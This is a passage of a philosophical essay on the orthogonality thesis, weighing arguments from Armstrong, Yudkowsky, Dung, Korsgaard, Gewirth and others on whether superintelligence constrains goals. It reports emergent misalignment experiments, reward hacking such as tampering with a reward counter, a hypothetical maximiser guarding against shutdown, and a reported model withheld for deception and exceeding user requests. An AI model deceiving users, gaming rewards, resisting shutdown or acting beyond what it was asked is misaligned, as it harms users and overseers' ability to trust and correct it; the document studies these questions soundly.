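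In the example of the society, people make paperclips for money, so they want paperclips only as a means. A critic can accept that very intelligent agents might do this and still deny that they could want paperclips for their own sake. Armstrong answers that a man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything, without any change in his intelligence, and that engineers could build the gunman and the worker into a single machine. The gunman part would only have to count paperclips and punish the worker part when there were too few. A philosopher might say that paperclips are the final goal of only one part, but the whole machine would behave like a paperclip maximiser.

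AIXI supports the thesis less well than Armstrong suggests. Yudkowsky points out that a computable version, AIXI-tl, can have goals only about its sensory inputs, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds in the world. If it received a reward for each paperclip, its final goal would be the reward, and it might do better by tampering with the paperclip counter than by making paperclips. Yudkowsky doesn't see this as a problem for the thesis, which requires only that for each goal there is some possible design that can have it. But defenders still need a different example for goals about the outside world.

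### What people could build

Even if an agent could exist, it might be impossible for anyone to build. For machines of roughly human ability, Armstrong starts from the variety of human goals, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. If anyone has had a certain goal, a digital copy of that person's brain would have it too. He then suggests ways to go further, which he admits are more speculative. For example, engineers might take a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of people he never meets, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips".

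He distinguishes two claims about superintelligent machines that would contradict the thesis. "Convergence" is the claim that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker claim that some large categories of goals would be out of reach. Critics usually argue for convergence, though incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis.

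Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely. A designer who wants paperclips will try to build a machine that keeps pursuing them. Convergence implies that she will fail even if she knows about the danger and takes every precaution. Armstrong also thinks convergence sounds plausible only because of how people word it. "All rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds reasonable, while "all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. He concedes that his argument is weaker against incompleteness.

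His best argument concerns Oracles, superintelligent machines that only answer questions, and do so accurately. If people could build one, they could connect it to a machine of human-level ability whose goal is to make paperclips. That machine would ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that led to the most paperclips. Together, the two would form a superintelligence with that goal. So anyone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody could build an Oracle.

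A critic might answer that the less intelligent machine would ask poor questions, but it could ask which plan would produce the most paperclips and leave the hard thinking to the Oracle. The critic could also say that anything able to answer such questions would need goals of its own, and that with enough understanding it would refuse to help. This position is consistent, but it requires that every possible machine that could answer the question would refuse or fail. It isn't enough that moral knowledge moves some agents. Armstrong claims only to have made his thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it.

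### A machine that asks only factual questions

Yudkowsky gives some arguments for the weak form of the thesis, which says that a paperclip maximiser is possible, and others for the strong form, which says that it need not have any special defects. His simplest argument is that there are very many possible minds. If a design takes a million bits to write down, there are 2^1,000,000 designs, and the claim that none of them wants paperclips has that many chances to be false. One commenter compared this to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many numbers. The comparison is fair, and Yudkowsky grants that the same reasoning would favour minds that think 2 + 2 = 5.

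His example of the aliens who pay for paperclips is much more useful. People working for the aliens and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would both have to work out how many paperclips a plan would produce and how to find a plan that would produce a lot. The strong form could still be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by never noticing how pointless they were. A superintelligence that made them for pay wouldn't need that blind spot, and so could be more intelligent.

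Yudkowsky adds that a paperclip maximiser could be built so that it only has to answer factual questions. It dismantles a person for raw material because it has worked out that this would lead to more paperclips, and it does whatever leads to more paperclips. It need not think that human life has little value or that paperclips are good.

Yudkowsky says this requires only a "much weaker version of Hume's thesis" about "is" and "ought", namely that we can settle plain questions of fact without first settling what ought to be. For example, we can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether it would be better to go outside. A moral realist who thinks Hume was wrong, and that some facts imply moral conclusions, can accept this. She can also accept that many moral questions depend on facts, because Yudkowsky claims only that the facts don't depend on the answers to moral questions.

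Choosing which facts to investigate is harder to fit into this picture. No agent can investigate everything, so it needs some way of ranking questions. Yudkowsky answers that the machine can rank them by how much the answers would help it make paperclips. It would study electromagnetism because it is useful, even if the machine had no curiosity. *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post, objects that judgements about the value and justification of goals emerge in any agent that pursues a goal. That may be true of intermediate goals, since a machine that prefers one iron mine to another is valuing something, but preferring the mine with more iron is not a moral judgement.

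Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's article, thought that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high. He agreed that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, but doubted whether efficient ones could. A system that only expands its own influence might have an advantage, because it wouldn't have to keep its internal processes working toward some other goal. He also thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be a goal that an efficient agent couldn't have. If he is right, the thesis being false could be very bad for people.

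### Learning from rewards

Dung argues from machines that already exist. He says that to undermine the thesis, a critic has to show that an agent must have particular goals before it can have or learn certain abilities. Current methods provide evidence against such a requirement. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more. Developers choose the reward, and Dung says the system can learn to earn a lot of more or less any reward they choose.

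A system with a badly chosen reward can be superhumanly good at pursuing a pointless goal. For example, developers often reward a system for its score in a video game, and the system finds a way to collect points without playing the game as they intended, such as moving in circles forever.

Dung treats the reward function as the system's final goal, because he thinks that attributing a goal to something means describing a pattern in its behaviour. This is debatable, because a system might end up wanting something other than its reward, just as many people use contraception even though evolution rewarded our ancestors for having children. We would then learn less from training about which goals can go with which abilities, since developers would know what they had rewarded but not what the system wanted.

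Dung admits that his argument has several limits. Rewards can't be too rare, because a system that gets a reward only for curing cancer may never have a first success to learn from. Nobody knows whether a wide variety of rewards could teach the full range of complex real-world skills a superintelligence would need. If only some rewards could, its possible goals would be somewhat constrained. The argument may also not extend to systems that learn only by imitating examples, which some philosophers think can't have goals at all. Dung therefore claims only that there is some reason to think the thesis holds for superintelligence if developers produce it by reinforcement learning.

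### From possible to likely

None of these arguments shows which goals a superintelligence would probably have. The Effective Altruism Forum post that accuses supporters of confusing the two questions raises this objection to Armstrong in particular. Even if everything on his list of what a critic must believe is false, intelligent machines could still nearly always have decent goals. For example, most developers don't want to destroy the world, and if decent goals are about as easy to build in as any others, most machines will have them.

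Armstrong can fairly reply that he never denied this. He says that real developers will aim at a narrow range of goals, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. But in his conclusion he says that "there are no shortcuts" to finding out what an agent wants. That goes beyond his argument, because if nearly all superintelligent machines came from careful and successful developers, a machine's superintelligence would be good evidence about its goals.

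*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 LessWrong post by lumpenspace, started a long argument about which goals an advanced AI is likely to have. He accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But he rejects the expectation that a machine which keeps improving itself would stay devoted to some trivial goal from its training. "Paperclip" is a rough human concept, and he thinks a machine whose understanding of physics kept changing would have to spend resources repeatedly working out what counted as one. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake wouldn't have to do this, so they would tend to win. He expects the winners to want ever more intelligence, but doesn't expect them to be kind to people.

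Several commenters answered that lumpenspace's argument has nothing to do with the thesis. One said that goals are obviously not all equally likely to come out of a competition, and that even the strong form of the thesis doesn't imply that they are. He read the strong form as being about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build in a universe without competitors. This seems to be the right reading of Yudkowsky. But another defender endorsed the claim that there is a significant risk of a superintelligence with a worthless goal, and lumpenspace's argument does bear on that claim because it is about likelihood.

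How much a disadvantage matters depends on the kind of competition. In his comments on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano considered two projects racing to take over the world, where luck typically doubles or halves a project's productivity. A project that is 5% less productive still wins about 48% of the time. But if two equally large groups of machines copy themselves for 100 generations, and the paperclip maximisers make 5% fewer copies each time, they end up outnumbered by about 170 to 1. So lumpenspace's argument is much stronger for a long competition among many machines than for a single race.

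He recognises that one machine might win early and prevent any further competition, and calls this the real crux. He answers that staying in control would still take a great deal of intelligence, since the winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats. But a paperclip maximiser could be very intelligent without valuing intelligence for its own sake. Once it had no rivals, a 5% inefficiency would reduce the number of paperclips it made but would not necessarily make it lose control.

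### Whether intelligence needs many values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, Francis Heylighen argues that an agent with only one goal couldn't be very intelligent. He thinks animals' values act as filters on an overwhelmingly complicated world, and an agent without such filters would have to consider everything. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns per game, has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. The real world is far more complicated. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to remove every obstacle would have to think about hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and how its plans for each would affect the others.

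With this many possibilities, no agent can plan by checking them all, whether it is a charity or a paperclip maximiser. It doesn't follow that an agent needs many final goals to decide what to check. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10^88 sequences, by concentrating on moves that might help them win. A paperclip maximiser could likewise concentrate on whatever affected paperclips, including termites if they were eating the warehouse.

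Heylighen would say that chess is a small, closed world and that its rules of thumb don't work elsewhere. This is a reasonable point, and nobody has shown that a single goal is enough to guide attention in the real world. But people working for the aliens who pay for paperclips would manage perfectly well using their ordinary sense of what is relevant. Heylighen would have to explain why a machine couldn't have the same skill without also having those people's values.

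He thinks language models such as ChatGPT pick up human values along with human knowledge, because they learn to continue human writing, which mostly condemns murder and theft. He says a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. This may describe how most models behave most of the time, but experiments since 2025 show that the good behaviour is easier to undo than he suggests.

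### What trained models show

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the first of these experiments, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They took a well-behaved language model and trained it further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the misaligned answers largely disappeared.

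Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect in three families of models, including one model with only half a billion parameters. With new training data, its models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, up from an earlier 6%, and coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 69%. The improvement in coherence matters because a model that gives incoherent answers has become less capable as well as less aligned.

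One explanation is that the model treats the bad code as evidence about the kind of person who would write it, and starts to write like that person in general. The security-course result fits this, since an honest teacher might write the same code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* adds some evidence. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that existed before the extra training. Suppressing the pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without the extra training raised them to as much as 45.4%.

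Soligo (2025) found that models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and advice about extreme sports developed very similar internal patterns. She also found that a model can learn to be bad in only one area, such as medicine. But ordinary training consistently produced models that were bad in general, even when the researchers mixed in good advice on other subjects. Both kinds of model are possible, but these methods are much more likely to produce one that is bad in general.

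So in current models, different kinds of bad behaviour tend to occur together. If "orthogonal" meant that all combinations of traits are equally likely, it would be the wrong word for these models. Good behaviour may also spread from one area to another, as Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, discusses in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the finding a minor positive update. They think it makes relatively weak AIs more useful than they had expected, but don't think it helps much with dangerous ones.

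The evidence is unsettled. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. They also found that most of the quick recovery that earlier work had attributed to a little good data disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied across questions and was partly predictable from the model's internal activity before the extra training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour may misbehave in entirely different ways, and proposes measuring eight kinds separately. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines whether models that develop similar patterns rely on the same internal components,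 which is also unclear.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a more capable system, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

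This is some evidence against the hope that more capable models will automatically behave better. But it is only one model, and OpenAI's decision to withhold it also supports the critics who say that developers will filter out badly behaved machines, although developers can do this only if their tests catch the problem.

Neither the emergent misalignment results nor GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior tests the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. The models in these studies are not superintelligent, and it is unclear whether they have final goals. A model that praises a dictator may be playing a character, and one that exceeds its instructions may only be pursuing its assigned task too aggressively. Perfect behavior by every future model wouldn't refute the thesis either, since the thesis is only about which agents are possible.

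## The Kantian objection: reason sets ends as well as means

Bostrom can allow that it is irrational to care only about paperclips, because by "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction and planning. Kantians doubt that this skill can be separated from reasoning about ends. They follow Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, in thinking that reason governs what people aim at as well as how they get it. Some add that anyone who reasons about means has already accepted standards for her ends, including moral ones. If they are right, a machine that planned brilliantly but ignored morality would be breaking rules it relied on whenever it made a plan.

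### The lying promise

Kant distinguished two kinds of rational requirement. A hypothetical imperative depends on an end that someone has. For example, if you want to be healthy, you ought to exercise. A categorical imperative applies to everyone, whatever they want. Kant thought morality rested on a single categorical imperative, which in its best-known version requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

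In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant gives the example of a man who needs a loan. The man knows that he will never be able to repay it, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. So he considers acting on this principle: whenever I am short of money, I will borrow and promise to repay, although I know I never will.

To test the principle, the man has to imagine that everyone in need acts on it, as if by a law of nature. Lenders would soon stop believing such promises, and his plan works only if a lender believes him. He therefore can't will that everyone act on his principle and also will to get money by acting on it himself.

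Kant objects that the man depends on other people not doing what he does. One lie won't ruin the credit system, and Kant doesn't claim it will. The man's reason for wanting the money makes no difference, so the principle fails in the same way for a father buying medicine and for a machine buying steel to make paperclips.

When Kant says that pure reason can be practical, he means that the man can work out by reasoning alone that he must not make the promise, and that this conclusion can stop him even if honesty would satisfy none of his desires. Hume denied both claims. In the preface to the same book, titled *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* in an older translation, Kant also wrote that we must not look for the basis of obligation in human nature. His argument should apply to anything that reasons, including a machine, while we could learn nothing about a machine from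 Hume's sympathy or Brink's deep human desires.

The test has well-known difficulties. Suppose the man decides to lie only on rainy Tuesdays, and only to lenders called Otto. Everyone could follow that principle without doing much harm to lending. Kantians answer that the rain and the name aren't part of why he is lying, so they don't belong in his principle. That seems right, but it means nobody can apply the test without first judging what the man's real principle is.

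### What reason requires and what moves people

In *Skepticism about practical reason*, first published in 1986, Korsgaard (1996) distinguishes two doubts about Kant's view. Content scepticism is the doubt that reasoning alone can tell anyone what to do, for instance because the test of universal law doesn't rule anything out. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that reasoning alone could get anyone to act. Humeans treat the second as an argument in its own right. They say that even if reason did forbid the lying promise, knowing this would not stop the man unless he cared. Korsgaard argues that the second doubt has no force apart from the first.

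Korsgaard agrees that a reason must be able to motivate, but thinks Humeans misstate the requirement. A reason must be able to motivate people insofar as they are rational, and people often aren't. Imagine that Nadia wants to sit an exam, knows that she must register by Friday, and has the completed form on her desk, but doesn't send it in time. Hume would have to say that she didn't want to sit the exam, or that she wanted something else more. Korsgaard would say that Nadia may simply have been irrational, perhaps because of grief, rage or illness. We would still think she had a reason to send the form.

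The borrower may be like Nadia. If he sees that he shouldn't make the promise and makes it anyway, he may be failing to respond to a reason he has. So a Humean can't show that reason permits the promise by pointing to people who make such promises without a qualm. She would have to show that reason includes no requirement against making it, which is content scepticism. If there is such a requirement, being moved by it is part of being rational. Williams held that a reason must connect with something in a person's motivational set. Korsgaard likewise replies that every rational being's set may include a capacity to be moved by rational requirements.

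She supports this by comparing action with belief. A rational person who accepts the premises of a sound argument and sees that the conclusion follows will believe the conclusion. It would be odd to ask what further desire made them believe it.

Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, thinks the comparison breaks down where Korsgaard needs it. Nobody has to move to believe something, but acting involves moving, and Humeans can explain what produces the movement. Korsgaard can explain why a reason sometimes fails to move a person, but when it succeeds, she says only that the person was rational. Russell compares this to claiming that some flames are cold and still set things alight, and explaining it by saying that any flammable object catches fire when a flame touches it, since otherwise it wouldn't be flammable.

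Kant saw a difficulty here, writing in the *Groundwork* that it is impossible to see how a mere thought could produce pleasure or displeasure. Korsgaard also admitted in a later essay that she may have seemed to settle the matter by stipulation.

Korsgaard does show that if some people are unmoved by a supposed requirement of reason, that is no evidence against it. But Russell's point matters more for the orthogonality thesis. Korsgaard's 1986 argument gives grounds to expect good behaviour only from machines that are rational in her sense, and a machine that plans superbly might not be. She needs a reason to think that good planning comes with the other parts of rationality, and she tries to give one in her later work.

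### From means to ends

Most philosophers think it obvious that people ought to take the means to their ends, and ask only whether reason requires anything else. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asks why people ought to take the means to their ends at all.

Suppose Tom decides to learn the piano, which he can do only by practising every day. By Wednesday he is watching television instead. If his end is whatever he most wants at the moment, he has made no mistake, because on Wednesday he most wants to watch television. Nobody could then break the rule that people must take the means to their ends, so the rule would only describe what people do. For Tom to have gone wrong, his decision must still have some authority over him on Wednesday, even though he no longer feels like practising. So he must have some reason to pursue the end besides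 wanting to. Korsgaard concludes that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also ends they are required to have.

*Korsgaard on Hypothetical Imperatives (2006)* denies that there is a serious worry about why anyone should care about taking the means to her ends. But even if there is, and Korsgaard's answer to it is correct, the ends need not be moral. Tom may need only a rule such as "stick to your decisions unless you learn something new", which a paperclip maximiser would follow far better than he does.

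The machine may not need a rule at all. Tom needs one because he can be tempted by the television, but a machine that always takes the highest-scoring action will order the steel whether or not it ought to in any sense. Korsgaard could say that such a machine isn't really reasoning about what to do, since nothing would count as its getting this wrong. She may be right, but that wouldn't change what the machine does.

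Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, gives a more ambitious argument, which begins from the difference between wanting an end and willing it. Plenty of people want to be fit. To will it is to set oneself to bring it about, and so to make oneself its cause. According to Korsgaard, two things follow:

- A cause has to be effective, so someone who wills an end must take the means. This is the hypothetical imperative.
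- The effect has to be her own doing, rather than the work of something that is merely operating through her. So she must act on a principle that she herself accepts as a law for her conduct. If she doesn't take this law from some further authority, all that can make it a law is its universal form, and this leads to the categorical imperative.

On this view, which philosophers call constitutivism, both imperatives are constitutive of action: trying to meet them is part of what acting is. A thing can fail to meet a constitutive standard and still be a thing of that kind. A blunt knife is still a knife, but a bad one, because knives are for cutting. Similarly, on Korsgaard's account, the lying borrower still acts, but he acts badly by a standard that comes from what action is.

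An agent can't avoid having to decide what to do by pointing out that somebody programmed it. Korsgaard imagines that a device in your brain determines everything you think today. You decide to work, then realise that the device must have produced that decision. You rebel and go shopping, then realise that the device must have produced that decision too. Knowing about the device doesn't help you decide what to do, so you have to ignore it and choose as if you were free. A machine that really deliberated would be in the same position, and could not settle whether to make paperclips by observing that its designers had made it want to.

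Korsgaard acknowledges that the argument needs a further step, from acting on one's own principles to acting on principles that one would accept as laws for anyone in the same circumstances. A gangster can live by a strict code without caring whether other people could live by it. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued that people treat their ends as worth pursuing because they have chosen them. On her account, they must therefore value their own power to choose. If reasons are public, meaning that one person's reasons have a claim on everyone else, they must also value that power in other people.

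This is a lot to derive from the bare idea of action. Wallace (2001) calls the approach "extremely ambitious", and Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, reports something like a consensus that nothing substantive follows from any account of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. Samuel thinks this consensus misses Korsgaard's purpose, which was to explain why morality has a grip on us, rather than to derive it from premises nobody could reject. Samuel may well be right about Korsgaard, but someone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis needs the derivation, because an explanation of morality's grip on us may not apply to a very intelligent machine.

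Kant thought that a being could reason about means without recognizing morality. In a footnote in his book on religion, he imagined "the most rational being of this world" working out how to satisfy its inclinations as fully as possible without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. If we did not find that law within us, he wrote, "no amount of subtle reasoning on our part would produce it". Korsgaard quotes the passage as evidence of Kant's mistake. If it wasn't a mistake, then Kant, who insisted that morality comes from reason, also accepted that a brilliant planner could have no morality.

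### Gewirth's derivation and Kornai's machine

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the fact that people act for purposes. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that every agent must accept the Principle of Generic Consistency, according to which all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. An agent is supposed to be able to follow the argument from her own point of view:

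1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, at least in the sense that I value it.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, and other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent, so every agent has it.

Suppose Maria values the bakery she is opening. She can't run it if somebody locks her up or lets her starve, so she had better value being free and fed. The argument is plausible as far as step 4, but step 5 doesn't clearly follow. Maria's need for freedom gives her a good reason to want people not to lock her up, but it isn't clear why it should make her think that they ought not to, let alone that they have a reason not to. A paperclip maximiser could stop at step 4. It would take precautions against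 anyone who might switch it off, but it wouldn't have to think that they would be wronging it.

The mathematical linguist András Kornai applied Gewirth's argument to AI in a 2014 paper on limiting the impact of artificial general intelligence. He assumed that such a machine could recognise itself and humans as agents who act on purposes they have chosen. He argued that it would then have to respect everyone's freedom and well-being or contradict itself.

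*General purpose intelligence* cites Kornai's proposal as an example of the surprisingly common view that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, the view Armstrong was writing against. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, instead describe it as a safety mechanism for agents that engineers design to follow Gewirth's principle. Only the first reading would threaten the orthogonality thesis, because if engineers have to build the principle in, they could presumably also leave it out.

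Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. The proof passed, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used software to find a situation in which all the premises are true, which shows that the premises don't contradict one another.

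The program cannot check whether the premises are true, and the proof needs some that Gewirth did not state. The table lists them in ordinary English.

| Added premise | What someone might object |
|---|---|
| If something is necessarily good for an agent, then it ought to be so, provided that it is possible. | Other people may not care what is good for her. |
| If something ought to be so, then it also ought to be possible. | This goes further than the familiar idea that "ought" implies "can". |
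| Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not actually possible. | If an earthquake traps Maria, it follows that somebody has interfered with her. |

The first of these premises supplies much of the argument that critics thought Gewirth could not provide. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller present it as an instrumental obligation from the agent's own perspective, but the "ought" in their formula does not specify whose obligation it is. Once it is true that Maria ought to be free, the proof can proceed to the conclusion that nobody ought to interfere with her freedom. Someone who accepts only that Maria ought to look after her freedom, given what she wants, will reject the premise. The formalisation is useful because it shows exactly where such a person should object.

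Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they aren't defending Gewirth's theory and that the value of their work doesn't depend on whether Kornai is right. They do hope to test Kornai's claim by putting the theory into virtual agents.

Even if every premise were true, a machine that denied people's rights would only be contradicting itself. People often hold inconsistent moral opinions without becoming worse at chemistry. It is hard to see why inconsistency about rights would interfere with making paperclips, as inconsistency about steel prices would.

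### Shmagents and coherent monsters

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) contains the best-known objection to constitutivism. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent unless she is trying to meet certain standards. Enoch imagines someone who replies that she is happy to be a "shmagent" instead, which is very like an agent but lacks the aim supposedly essential to agency.

Enoch compares her to someone at a chessboard. Perhaps you aren't playing chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent, in which case a child who moves the pieces around to make pretty patterns isn't playing chess. But this gives the child a reason to try for checkmate only if she already has a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks the standards of agency likewise give someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent.

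Constitutivists such as Luca Ferrero reply that people can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents. Anyone who asks whether she has a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons and preparing to act on them, which is what agents do, so no one can ask the question from outside agency. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to care about winning it.

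This dispute is fairly even when it concerns human beings. The constitutivist's reply seems much weaker against a machine, because it depends on the shmagent asking for a reason. A paperclip maximiser can go on making paperclips without asking for one, so nobody could accuse it of presupposing what it denies.

Sharon Street accepts much of Korsgaard's approach but rejects its moral conclusion. She agrees that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own point of view as someone who values things. She also agrees that some standards are constitutive of valuing. If a man says he has every reason to catch the 9.15 train, knows he must leave now to catch it, and sees no reason at all to leave, then he doesn't really value catching it. But Street thinks only formal standards like this one follow from valuing as such, and everything else depends on what the person already happens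 to value. She calls this view Humean constructivism.

Street accepts that, on her view, an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture people, and who makes no mistake of fact or logic, has most reason to torture them. She has also defended the coherence of Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She doubts that we will ever meet such people, because evolution gave human beings starting points very different from theirs, but this reason for doubt does not extend to machines.

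Korsgaard and Street disagree about what happens when someone steps back from everything she values and asks whether any of it is worth valuing. Korsgaard thinks this person can answer only by valuing her own humanity. Street replies that someone who has set aside all her values has no standard by which an answer could be right or wrong, so the question doesn't need an answer and she can go back to the values she has. Street seems right, and if so, a machine that cared only about paperclips could reflect on its goal indefinitely and then return to it.

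### Whether a paperclip maximiser is an agent

Korsgaard, Enoch and Street were writing about human beings, and their works discussed here don't mention Bostrom, so any claim about what Korsgaard's theory implies for a paperclip maximiser is a reconstruction. Kornai did apply Gewirth's argument to AI, and Armstrong treated the result as a rival to the orthogonality thesis.

In her best-known picture of agency, people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Critics have complained that this places desires outside reason, where they can have no bearing on what a person ought to do. In *The Kantian's Desire*, Pendlebury answers that reason can give a desire that bearing even if the desire came from somewhere else. On this account, it would matter whether the machine could step back from its desire for paperclips, but not that programmers had put the desire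 there.

Yudkowsky's machine asks only factual questions. Korsgaard would presumably say that it is therefore not an agent in her full sense, and that the categorical imperative doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to a shark. This reply would protect her theory from the counterexample, but it would only change what we call the machine's behavior. We could still predict that behavior, and it would be no less dangerous.

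A Kantian might answer that nothing could plan at a superhuman level without being able to reflect. A good planner has to question its evidence and its intermediate goals, and perhaps a mind that can do this will eventually question its final goal. Dung reports that Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued along these lines. But questioning one thing doesn't always lead to questioning everything. The treasurer of a donkey sanctuary can examine every item in the budget for years without asking whether the sanctuary should exist. Similarly, nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to refuse to detonate because people will die, and in *General purpose intelligence* Armstrong asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. Kantians need to explain what would have to be added to the missile before the moral law applied to it, and why extra skill at hitting targets would add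 it.

Suppose, though, that the machine does reflect, and applies Kant's test to the principle that it will take anyone apart if this leads to more paperclips. It has to imagine everyone acting on the same principle, including towards itself. It can accept this, because if its own parts would be more useful as paperclips, it would want somebody to use them. Unlike the borrower's plan, the machine's plan doesn't depend on others acting differently.

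Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), say that killing fails the test because we can't imagine a world in which it is a universal law, since there would be no people left. But the machine could imagine that world in detail, as one full of paperclips.

Another version of the categorical imperative tells people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means, which plainly forbids taking people apart for their atoms. To show that the machine must accept this version, Korsgaard would need her argument that anyone who values an end must value the power to choose ends. But the machine might think paperclips are worth making no matter who chose them, and value its own power of choice only as a means of making them.

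In a 1999 essay on Plato and Kant, Korsgaard discusses a similar character, the tyrant of Plato's *Republic*, whose whole soul serves a single obsession. She thinks he governs himself badly and that his actions are defective as actions. Perhaps the same is true of a reflective paperclip maximiser. But Plato's tyrant gets a great deal done. If an agent can break a constitutive standard and still get what it wants, the standard doesn't limit what a very capable agent might want. To refute the orthogonality thesis, a Kantian would have to show that breaking the standard makes an agent worse at planning, not only worse as an agent.

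### Machines without practical reason

Other Kantians hold that no machine could have practical reason. Schönecker defends this view in another chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, beginning with an argument from freedom. On Kant's view, moral obligation makes sense only for beings that are free from being determined by natural causes. Computers obey the laws of physics, so they aren't free and can't have practical reason. Adding randomness wouldn't make them free, because freedom in Kant's sense means governing oneself by a law, and chance follows no law.

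This argument is somewhat hasty, because human brains obey the laws of physics too. Kant could call people free only by supposing that they also belong to a world beyond the one physics describes. Someone who accepts this about people would need a further reason to deny it about computers.

Schönecker puts more weight on moral feeling. On Schönecker's reading, people grasp through a feeling of respect that the moral law binds them, even though Kant has a reputation for leaving feelings out of ethics. The borrower learns through reason what the law forbids, and through respect that it fully binds him. A computer might run Kant's test and reliably avoid lying promises, but because it would feel nothing, it would act only in accordance with duty and never from duty.

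Schönecker uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary to argue that computers have no feelings. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, which she did not know from the physical facts. Schönecker argues that the same is true of feelings, so having one takes more than going through the right physical or computational states.

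Schönecker admits two problems. The first is that Kant thought a holy being, such as God, would do what is right without any feeling of respect, because it would have no contrary inclinations to overcome, and someone might say the same of a computer running flawless moral software. Schönecker answers that a holy being wills what is good, whereas a computer wills nothing. The second problem is that if minds evolved out of unfeeling matter, one might also develop out of a computer. He concedes this is possible but thinks it very unlikely. He says that even a single living cell is extremely complex, and that there is no more reason to credit a computer with a mind than a sewing machine. That comparison seems too confident, since a computer that can hold a conversation at least behaves more like something with a mind than a sewing machine does.

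None of this counts against the orthogonality thesis. Schönecker is willing to grant that computers think, in the sense of combining information, without being conscious of anything. If he is right, a computer could be an outstanding planner and still be incapable of being moved by the moral law, however much ethics it had read. Bostrom would only have to be careful with the word "goal", because Schönecker denies that computers have a will. Willing is always directed at something, and he thinks a computer's states are not. On this view, a computer could not strictly want paperclips, but it could still turn everything within reach into them.

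## The moral-realist objection: a superintelligence would learn what is right and do it

Kantians look for the basis of morality in what acting requires, but a moral realist can start from the more ordinary premise that very intelligent agents are good at finding things out. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence should discover them as it does other truths. The argument from moral knowledge includes the further claim that it would then act on them.

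In a 2023 essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog defends the argument. He puts his credence in the orthogonality thesis near 50% and objects to people treating it as obvious. He doesn't dismiss the danger, since he sees about an 8% chance that AI will end humanity.

### Whether a superintelligence would learn moral truths

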